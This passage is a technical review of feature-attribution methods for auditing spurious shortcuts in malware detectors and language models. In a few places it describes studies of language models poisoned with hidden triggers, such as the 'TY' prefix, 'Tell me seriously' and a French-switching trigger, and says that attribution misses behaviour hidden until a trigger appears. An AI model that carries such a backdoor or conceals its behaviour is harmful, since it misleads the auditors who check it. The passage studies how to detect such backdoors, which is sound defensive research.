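In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of the attribution goes to irrelevant bytes across a whole set of files, which neither study from 2019 had done. They analysed 210 malware files, 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign programs from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The two networks, both trained on EMBER, were MalConv, which reads 1 MB, and BBDNN, which has Coull and Gardner's design and reads 100 KB.

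For each file, Perasso and colleagues computed integrated gradients in 50 steps, starting from a file made up entirely of the padding symbol. They then measured the share of the attribution that fell in each of four regions. They considered three of these irrelevant to malice: the DOS header, the *slack bytes* between the end of one section and the start of the next, and any data appended after the last section. The fourth was the code, which they took to be the first section marked as executable, since malware often renames or removes the usual code section.

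If $a_i$ is the attribution of byte $i$ in file $x$, the share of region $R$ is

$$r_R=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{\sum_{i\in R(x)}a_i^2}{\sum_{i}a_i^2}$$

where $X$ is the set of files. The aggregate score is the share of the code minus the shares of the three irrelevant regions, so a positive score means that the code received more than the other three together. The last two columns of the table follow from the published shares by subtraction.

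| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Appended data | Rest of the file | Score for this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 | 0.2328 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 | 0.3495 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0492 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 | 0.4139 |

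Code receives the largest share of the attribution in every row. But in benign files, slack bytes, which are only filler, receive about 26% of it for MalConv and 41% for BBDNN.

The published aggregate scores don't match these rows. With equal numbers of benign and malicious files, each network's score should be the average of its two rows, 0.291 for MalConv and 0.232 for BBDNN. Perasso and colleagues report 0.2939 and 0.2502. These gaps are too large to come from rounding. A slightly uneven mix of files could explain both gaps only if the mix differed between the networks, with 52% malware for one and 55% for the other.

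The error doesn't change which network ranks higher, but the ranking means little. MalConv scores lower than BBDNN on malware, so its overall lead comes entirely from its much higher score on benign files.

Perasso and colleagues proposed using the score to judge which network is better suited to practical use. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by an overlapping team, ranks the two networks in the opposite order. Both were trained on the same EMBER files and tested on programs from later years. BBDNN's average F1 score was 0.67 and MalConv's was 0.52. On a 0-to-1 scale of resistance to manipulated files, BBDNN scored 0.79 and MalConv 0.18. Part of that second gap may reflect BBDNN's shorter input, since an attacker gains nothing by inserting bytes that the network never reads. The network with the higher share for the code did worse on both tests.

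### Why the shares are hard to interpret

Each region's share of the attribution depends on how one adds up the scores. Suppose a header has two bytes with attributions of +3 and −3, and the code has four bytes with +1 each. Adding the signed scores, as Demetrio and colleagues did, gives the header 0 and the code 4, so the code gets all the credit. Squaring them first, as Perasso and colleagues did, gives the header 18 and the code 4, so the header gets 82%. Signed sums let opposing effects cancel. Squaring prevents this, but it removes the sign that shows whether a region pushed towards "malicious" or "benign", and it gives a few large scores more weight than many small ones.

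Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that longer regions can accumulate more attribution because they have more bytes, so the code's lead may also partly reflect its size. The DOS header received 2 to 3% of BBDNN's total attribution, even though it makes up less than 0.1% of a full 100 KB input. The aggregate score doesn't show how high the header's attribution was per byte.

The result for slack bytes may depend even more on the baseline, because slack usually consists of zeros. If the baseline is an empty file, a zero byte differs from the padding symbol and can receive attribution. If it is a file full of zeros, every zero in the slack matches the baseline, so its gradient is multiplied by zero and its attribution is exactly zero. The 26% and 41% would then mostly disappear, even though the networks had not changed.

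Demetrio and colleagues had considered both baselines. They chose the empty file because MalConv's output for it showed no sign of malice, whereas MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't make the comparison with zeros wrong. Attribution from the empty file measures the effect of the slack being there at all, while attribution from zeros measures the effect of its contents. A reader who asks whether a model relies on "unused space" could mean either effect.

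The zeros for appended data need a different explanation. Appended data comes at the end of a file, and both networks cut off long files, so they may never have received it. In the first version of the study, Perasso and colleagues stated that most of the files were longer than MalConv's 1 MB limit, but in the published version they report that 100 of the 420 files exceed that limit and 283 exceed BBDNN's limit of 100 KB. MalConv therefore received 320 files in full, and a share of exactly zero is surprising if any of them had appended data. Perhaps none did, or perhaps the software meant to select those bytes selected nothing. Perasso and colleagues don't report how many files had appended data, which is unfortunate because this region normally holds the signing certificates that stood out in Mohammed and Zhang's audit.

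The benign files are a further problem because they all came from one Windows folder. Raff and colleagues had already warned that a model trained on benign files from a clean Windows installation learns to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". Perasso and colleagues used the folder only for the analysis, so their networks didn't learn this shortcut from it. But the rows for benign files describe Microsoft's system files rather than benign files in general. If Microsoft's build settings leave larger gaps between sections than most malware authors' settings do, these files would have more slack space that could receive attribution.

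A broader collection would help settle this. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) draws its 198,461 benign files from several software collections, a Windows installation image and the contents of installers. It matches them to the malware by file type and by whether they are 32-bit or 64-bit.

### Code can contain shortcuts too

The aggregate score counts all attribution to code as good. But QQSV, the compiler trace that Mohammed and Zhang found, consists of machine instructions, so a network that recognised compilers from their instructions would get an excellent score.

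In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained MalConv on a new collection and found that 86% of the attribution fell on the body of the file and only 0.8% on the DOS header. Demetrio and colleagues' attack on that header fooled this network on only one of 1,000 malicious files. Its AUC on ordinary test files was 0.999993, and by the standards of the earlier audits it looked sound.

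Canale had also set aside 3,634 benign files built with Microsoft's Visual C++ tools, which were used for none of the benign training files. On these the AUC fell to 0.958, and the network gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms on such files, it caught no malware. A model that used EMBER's features caught 99.2% at an even stricter threshold. The network had evidently learned to recognise the tools used to build its benign training files, and the shares for header and body did not show this.

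The attribution also didn't show which bytes were necessary. Classification worked as well on the first 4 KB of each file as on the whole file, even though most of the attribution went to the body. Perasso and colleagues could have run a similar check on their own result by overwriting the slack with other values and seeing whether the verdicts changed. Most programs would still have worked as before.

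### What the file format supplies, and what text lacks

Despite these problems, grouping bytes by file structure reduces a million scores to a few that a person can discuss. This works because the PE format is a public standard that defines what each region is for, and a parser can assign bytes to regions without using the detector. An auditor can therefore declare the DOS header irrelevant before seeing any scores.

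Other technical data have the same advantage. *X-SPUR* (2026), which detects attacks on the networks inside cars, uses a standard tool to split each message into named fields, then scores how surprising each field is. When it raises an alarm, an engineer can see, for example, that the message's length was unusual, without decoding anything.

Text has no standard of this kind. Some of a language model's input comes in parts with a known origin, such as the developer's instructions, the user's question and a document from a search. The software that assembles the input can record where each part begins, so an auditor could add up attributions by part and notice, say, that an answer about a drug dose depended heavily on the line with the user's name. This doesn't help within a single paragraph. A parser can label the subjects and verbs there, but no grammatical role is irrelevant to an answer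 in the way that most of the DOS header is irrelevant to Windows.

Experimenters can get around this by writing the text themselves from a template with marked places for a name, an occupation or a hint. They then know the regions as exactly as a PE parser does, but only in text they wrote. For other text, they could follow Coull and Gardner by joining neighbouring tokens whose scores have the same sign and asking a person what each segment means. But the person names the segments after the scores have singled them out, and by then it is easy to think of a reason why almost any phrase might matter.

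An audit can also group whole inputs instead of parts of them. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) does this with a detector that reads a file's first 50,000 bytes using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The test files were sorted by how random their bytes looked. In the most random group, which consists largely of packed or encrypted files, the detector wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files, compared with about 2% or less in every other group. Accuracy in that group was still 99.06%, because nearly all of its files were malware. This check needs no attribution and would work just as well on text, but an auditor has to suspect a property before sorting by it.

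Sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a language model's internal activity, can serve as units for attribution without anyone choosing them in advance. But naming these features requires interpreting the model under audit, whereas a PE parser labels the parts of a file the same way regardless of which detector processes it.

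## Does attribution find the feature the model really uses?

Most of the audits above used attribution to choose which columns or bytes to examine more closely, but had no ground truth to check the scores against. Mohseni and colleagues avoided this problem by working out mathematically what SHAP does with simple models whose workings they knew in full. Other groups planted a shortcut in the training data, confirmed that the model used it, and checked whether attribution methods ranked it first.

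### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

SHAP needs a model's expected score when only some features of a file are known. A detector can't run on half a row of numbers, so something has to fill the other columns. *Interventional* SHAP fills them with values from other files, whatever the known columns contain. *Conditional* SHAP uses only values that occur together with the known ones in the data. If $S$ is the set of known features, $x_S$ their values in this file, and $X$ a random file from the comparison data, the expected scores are

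$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$.

Mohseni and colleagues' first lemma, which is about the interventional version, shows that if two blocks of columns are statistically dependent, rows that combine one block from one file with the other block from another file are distributed differently from real rows. For example, such a row could combine the header of a program that has no import table with forty functions imported by a different program. No real file looks like that, and the training data contained no such row, but the detector's score for it still enters the attribution.

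### Credit for columns the model ignores

Conditional SHAP avoids most impossible rows, but it has problems of its own, which the other three lemmas describe.

The second lemma concerns redundancy. Suppose a detector uses a single column, the entropy of the file. Its average score is 0.5, and it gives one packed file 0.9, so the entropy column gets an attribution of 0.4. Now add three columns that the detector ignores, each of which determines the entropy exactly. Whichever of the four columns conditional SHAP reveals first gives the entropy away and moves the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. The remaining three add nothing. Each column comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.1. With $m$ such columns, the attribution of each is

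$$\phi_j=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{m}$$

| Column | Used by the detector | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Each of the three others | No | 0.1 | 0 |

If the detector also used an unrelated column that contributed 0.15, that column would rank first under conditional SHAP, even though entropy contributes more than twice as much to the score. Interventional SHAP assigns zero to the columns the detector ignores, because replacing their values never changes the output.

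The third lemma shows that an ignored column can get credit even if it is only loosely correlated with a used one. Let $B$ be the feature the detector uses, $g(B)$ its score, and $R$ a feature it ignores, with value $r$ in this file. Then conditional SHAP gives $R$

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

A hypothetical detector scores every packed file 0.9 and every unpacked file 0.1, without using signatures. If half of all files are packed, the average score is 0.5. If 80% of the unsigned files are packed, unsigned files average 0.74, and a missing signature gets an attribution of ½ × (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.12.

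The fourth lemma follows from the same formula. In a different collection, where companies both sign and pack their software, perhaps only 20% of the unsigned files are packed. Unsigned files then average 0.26, and a missing signature gets −0.12. A missing signature therefore appears to indicate malware in the first collection and a benign program in the second, although the same detector ignores signatures in both.

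### What the experiments add

Mohseni and colleagues trained two boosted-tree detectors, one LightGBM and one XGBoost, on each of three datasets (EMBER's 2018 data, EMBER2024 and BODMAS). All six were accurate, with AUCs between 0.953 and 0.996.

They first measured how strongly the feature groups depend on each other. In the 2018 data and BODMAS, the byte counts, strings and entropy columns were correlated. A common remedy for dilution, which Elastic's engineers used, is to add up the scores within each group. That helps less here because the redundant columns are in different groups. In EMBER2024 the main pattern was synergy, meaning that headers, signatures and imports gave more information about the label together than separately. But the researchers used correlation for the first two datasets and a different measure for the third, so the contrast may come from the measures as much as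 from the files.

They then added exact copies of existing columns to the 2018 data. When 20 columns have one copy each, the formula predicts that the originals will lose half their credit. In LightGBM, the originals' total credit fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. The loss stayed at around 40 to 50% as the number of copies rose to 100. In XGBoost, the average loss was 37.9%, but some feature groups lost more than 80%, and in others the original columns gained credit. Neither model's accuracy changed.

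This experiment is not a clean test of the lemma, which is about columns the model ignores. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how the trees choose between identical columns, and trees make that choice only during training. The usual SHAP algorithm for trees gives zero credit to any column that no tree splits on. So the detectors were probably retrained with the copies and used some of them. If so, the experiment shows that redundancy spreads credit across columns, which an auditor needs to know, but it doesn't show that SHAP gives credit to a column the model ignores. The only evidence offered for the third and fourth lemmas is the measured dependence between groups. The proofs hold regardless, but we don't know how often a sign flips in a real malware audit.

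### True to the model or true to the data

Mohseni and colleagues use a phrase from earlier work to describe the choice between the two versions, saying that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data. An audit for spurious reliance is meant to find what the model uses, so it needs the interventional version. If a detector ignores signatures, they should get an attribution of zero, however well they predict packing. The conditional version is better for finding columns that could stand in for a deleted one, such as those that still carried the compile date after Raff and Kapoor had removed it.

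The interventional version computes attributions partly from impossible files, and a single attribution can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a detector uses only a file's date and has an average score of 0.5. The date's attribution is then the file's score minus the average, so a file that scores exactly 0.5 gets an attribution of zero for its date, even though the detector uses nothing else. Averaging the absolute values of the attributions over many files would reveal that the detector relies on the date.

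Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats features separately when their effects simply add. Suppose an auditor looks at a feature's attribution for one input and has to decide whether the model would respond to a modest change in that feature. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly reporting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none, each for the least favourable model. For reasonably flexible models,

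$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on 20 inputs per network. They found the true answers by varying one feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. These results cover small changes to one feature or pixel, and packing a file is a large change. Instead of these methods, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, changing the feature, and running the model many times, an approach that also applies to large changes.

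### Planting words that decide the label

A planted shortcut tests attribution on a network that nobody can write down as a formula. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers. They used short movie reviews, long movie reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into each collection they planted one of three shortcuts, made of invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original texts:

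- a single token that gives away the label;
- a token that gives away the label only if a second token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order gives away the label.

They created each example by copying a random text, inserting the tokens at random places and setting the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone predicted the label.

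They then verified that the models relied on the planted tokens. On test texts where only the planted rule determined the label, every model got at least 99.7% right, while models of the same design trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts had dropped by less than one percentage point, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues used this ground truth to measure what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top, checking the top token for the first shortcut and the top two for the others. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest share across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

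| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder word | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method worked best on BERT. On the LSTM, whenever the shortcut had two tokens, it found only about half of the planted tokens, which usually means that it ranked one near the top and missed the other. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested for text, did badly on BERT. Using ten times as many steps along the path hardly helped, but changing the baseline often did.

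Small choices in the arithmetic mattered just as much. The gradient for one token is a long list of numbers, which the auditor must reduce to a single score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length gave the excellent BERT results in the first row. Taking the average, in which positive and negative numbers cancel, gave results between 0.34 and 0.46. Both versions appear in published work as "the gradient method".

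Without a planted shortcut, nobody could have known which ranking to believe. Bastings and colleagues show an ordinary film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against that idea by switching methods.

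These conditions were favourable because the shortcut predicted the label perfectly and consisted of one or two distinctive tokens, and the researchers knew how many to look for. They left out more abstract shortcuts, such as a grammatical pattern at a certain place in the text, because a person would be unlikely to recognise one from a dozen highlighted words.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

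In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed one of those advantages. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the marked class, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched.

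When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the attribution maps did highlight it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For models that relied on the tag, the average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the task and the method. But maps from clean models, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81 on the same images. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the clean model's maps scored higher than those of the model that relied on the tag (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who trusted such a map would wrongly conclude that the clean model used the tag.

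The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a model depended on it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A blur has no edge to highlight. A writing style spread across a whole text might be similarly hard to see in scores for individual words.

The researchers also tried images without any mark, which an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut is likely to inspect. They compared the maps of a model that relied on the tag with those of a clean model, expecting an effective method to produce different maps. They conclude that the methods failed to reveal the problem. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, around the level they call weak, so the maps did differ. That difference wouldn't help an auditor much, because the auditor has no clean version of the model for comparison, and a strange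 map of an untagged hand gives no hint of a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to the study, using its own way of scoring explanations, and argues that some of the methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people who saw no explanations gave the flawed model a median of 4. Those who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, so they were more hesitant but did not reject it. With a warning, the median for attribution maps was still 3. Only the group using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user supplies, so using it here requires someone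 to have already thought of the tag.

### Tests on language models that write text

Later experiments used models built to generate text instead of BERT. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) turned GPT-2, a small, early model of this kind, into a classifier of film reviews. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative reviews. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, so this shortcut was much rarer than the one in Bastings and colleagues' data.

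The effect was still large. The model recognised 84% of positive reviews with their original names, but 54% when they contained the "bad" actor's name. For negative reviews, the "good" actor's name reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every positive review with the "bad" actor and every negative review with the "good" one.

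Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same place. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method measures the contribution of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. When they switched off the heads it identified, the average harm from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than one point. That intervention is better evidence than the scores. The researchers acknowledge that if a model processes a whole sentence properly and collects its conclusion at the final full stop, their method wrongly attributes the conclusion to the full stop.

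In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution methods could find a decisive example in a prompt, rather than a shortcut. They used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained at least ten examples of a rule, but nearly all of them also fitted a second rule. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. Only one example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right. An attribution method passed if it gave that example the highest score.

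Integrated gradients did worst of the gradient methods on all six tasks, and the size of the gradient alone usually did best. Ye and colleagues suggest that a point halfway between a blank input and a prompt no longer represents the same task, so gradients collected there may be irrelevant. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had mattered worked better with larger models, at least on some tasks, but worse with longer prompts. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, and Sarpong and Commey point out that at a trillion parameters, the repeated runs needed for integrated gradients take too much compute to be practical.

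Erasing each example and checking how the answer changed worked best overall, but for four of five rule-finding tasks it ranked the decisive example first only 50 to 56% of the time in the smallest model. The model had default rules, and in one task, without the decisive example, it answered 98% of questions correctly when its default was the right rule and 0.5% when it wasn't. Erasing the example therefore made little difference to its answers on about half of the questions. Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of the method, but the model may not have needed the example. Correct answers don't prove that a model used the decisive example, so this ground truth is weaker than that of Bastings and colleagues.

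*CSO-LLM* (2026) has the case closest to a search for an unknown shortcut. A language model classified sentiment, and the planted phrase "Tell me seriously" made it answer "positive". The researchers scored the words in the vocabulary by how strongly they favoured that answer. "Seriously" ranked 830th, because hundreds of ordinary words with a strong sentiment scored higher. Filtering out words that the model classifies as positive would probably have removed "seriously" too.

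Other recent work tests attribution without planting anything. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) each remove the highest-scoring tokens from the inputs of six models and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. This test does intervene on the input, but a text missing its key words is as unnatural as a mixed row of file features, so the fall can come partly from the damage to the sentence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses SHAP to score 116 sparse autoencoder features inside a language model, then changes each one and records the effect. The correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the effect was 0.26 in one setting and 0.28 in another. SHAP's sign did not significantly predict the direction of the effect in either setting.

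### A shortcut that is absent from the input

Suppose two review classifiers give the same output on every text that doesn't mention Morgan Freeman, but one of them labels every text that does mention him "positive". SHAP, LIME and erasure explain a classifier's output on a text by deleting or masking some of its words and comparing the outputs. If a review doesn't mention Freeman, none of its altered versions do either, so both classifiers produce the same outputs and get identical attributions, no matter how much computing power is used.

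Malware features partly avoid this problem because a table records the absence of something as a value, whereas a text has no column for each word it doesn't contain. That value can get a high attribution score, as the missing file events did in Gwak and colleagues' logs.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the output that the signal makes more likely. This is sound advice for confirming a suspicion, but it only helps an auditor who already suspects a particular signal. This limitation is most serious for models trained to hide a behaviour until a particular trigger appears.

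Tracing a decision back to the training data can add useful evidence, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) identifies the regions of training images that most influenced a decision. It reports that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution misses, because the patch is visible in the training images. But the search still starts from a test image and its prediction. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on data in which the prefix "TY" changed the sentiment of the response. Its method identified the poisoned training examples with nearly 100% precision, starting from a prompt that had already produced the bad behaviour. Without the prefix, the models behaved normally, so there was no bad behaviour to trace.

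### From a hypothesis to a finding

A defender of attribution can accept all of this and reply that the scores only suggest where to look, and that a wrong suggestion does little harm because somebody will test it. In their event-log audit, Gwak and colleagues used new recordings to test a suspicion that SHAP had raised. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) makes such testing part of the method. Attribution selects the words to edit, and edits controlled for meaning are then used to find brittle decisions. The failures found this way included too much reliance on names and topical keywords.

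This defence is convincing only if someone runs the test. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies SHAP to phishing detectors and describes the highlighted words in misclassified emails as revealing the model's flawed reasoning, but highlights alone can't establish that. Before accepting such a finding, the auditor should replace only those words and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor should also add them to emails that lacked them, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag.

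The edit needs a control, because almost any change can move a model's output a little. Eshuijs and colleagues compared the planted actor's name with random names of the same length and gender, which separates the effect of that name from the effect of changing any name. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because neighbouring features may carry the same information, as they did in the VPN detector that Jacobs and colleagues audited.

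An intervention on an internal feature also has to test the specific claim made about that feature. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a planted trigger makes a language model answer in French. Some late-layer features can get high attributions because they help produce French text, but changing them doesn't control the trigger, so they don't explain why the model switched languages.

Even a confirmed effect shows only that the model uses the feature. Somebody who knows the task still has to judge whether it should.

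Testing every feature that an attribution method flags protects against false alarms, but it can't recover a shortcut that the method missed. No one who saw "seriously" ranked 830th would have thought to test it. Bastings and colleagues propose the best available check for such misses. The auditor picks a type of shortcut that seems likely, plants an example of it in a copy of the data, trains a model of the same design on that copy, and then examines the original model with whichever attribution method found the planted shortcut. This takes an afternoon for a detector with a few thousand columns, but for a large language model it may require another expensive training run. The result also applies only to the types of shortcut that somebody thought to plant.

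## Gender in a profession classifier: attribution to a language model's internal features

A biography can reveal a person's gender through "she", "husband", "née" or a first name. An attribution method that scores single words splits the credit for gender among them, and the split differs in every biography. But many of these words may have a similar effect inside a language model, and an auditor who could isolate that effect would have something like a "gender" column in a dataset. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this idea to audit a profession classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They identified the internal features the classifier used, picked out those unrelated to profession, and switched them off.

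### Learning a dictionary of features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called its activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters, each list has 512 entries. People can seldom recognise a meaning in an individual entry, or neuron. Marks and colleagues examined one neuron whose value rose on tokens beginning with a capital letter and fell on many others that had nothing obvious in common.

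A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite these lists as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{c}+\sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations, each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $s_j$ is how strongly that direction is present. The constant $\mathbf{c}$ is the same for every token, and the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each direction, together with its strength, is a *feature*. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths to minimise

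$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{a}\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_j s_j$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the network does best when it can describe each token with only a few. Nobody gives it a list of concepts. Researchers hope that recognisable concepts are what make such short descriptions possible.

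Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders, one for the token embeddings and three for each of Pythia's six layers. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on about two billion tokens of general text. Depending on its place in the model, an autoencoder used between 3 and 215 features per token on average and reproduced 83% to 99% of the variation in the activations.

A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, a person reads the passages in which it is most active and checks which next tokens become more or less likely when it is turned off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse". Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features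 averaged 52.8, randomly chosen neurons 32.6, and the features that mattered most to the profession classifier 81.5. The raters judged how clear a pattern looked, which is easier than establishing that a label is correct.

### Switching off gender

Marks and colleagues took their biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so no test on similar data could show whether a classifier used gender or profession. A separate balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers averaged Pythia's activations over each training biography and trained a linear classifier on these averages, leaving Pythia unchanged.

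They called their method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts by estimating what would happen if a feature were off:

$$\mathrm{IE}(s_j;x)=m(x\mid s_j=0)-m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's loss on biography $x$, which is high when the classifier gives the correct profession a low probability. A positive effect means the feature helped. Computing the effects exactly would take a separate run for each of more than 600,000 features, so Marks and colleagues estimated them using integrated gradients, with the feature's strength as the input and zero as the baseline. Zero is a more natural baseline for a feature than for a word, because most features are off on most tokens. The researchers compared estimated effects with exact ones on 30 inputs from a grammar task. A quicker method using a single gradient was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the early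 layers, and integrated gradients considerably reduced that error.

For the profession classifier, 67 features had effects above the researchers' threshold. They examined all 67 and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including the one that promoted "husband". They kept the one for "RN" and "nurse". They then fixed the 55 at zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses.

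Turning off a gender feature can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose a positive score means "nurse" and a negative score means "professor", and that in a male nurse's biography a feature for nursing terms adds 0.6 while a feature for male words subtracts 1.2. The total is −0.6, so the classifier predicts "professor". With the male feature off, the score is +0.6 and the prediction is correct.

For the final version of the study, Marks and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using dictionaries that Google had already released. They judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The table gives percentages on the balanced biographies. "Gender" is how often the verdict matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy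 on profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
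| Features off, chosen by a person (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on affinity to 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The four groups are equally large, so the first two columns also show how the classifier did when gender and profession conflicted. The original Pythia classifier was right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses, which means it followed gender in about three out of four conflicts. This reliance on gender was strong, though less complete than the reliance on packers in the experiment with "good" and "bad" packers. With the 55 features off, the classifier got 84.5% of the conflicting cases right, and 91.1% after retraining.

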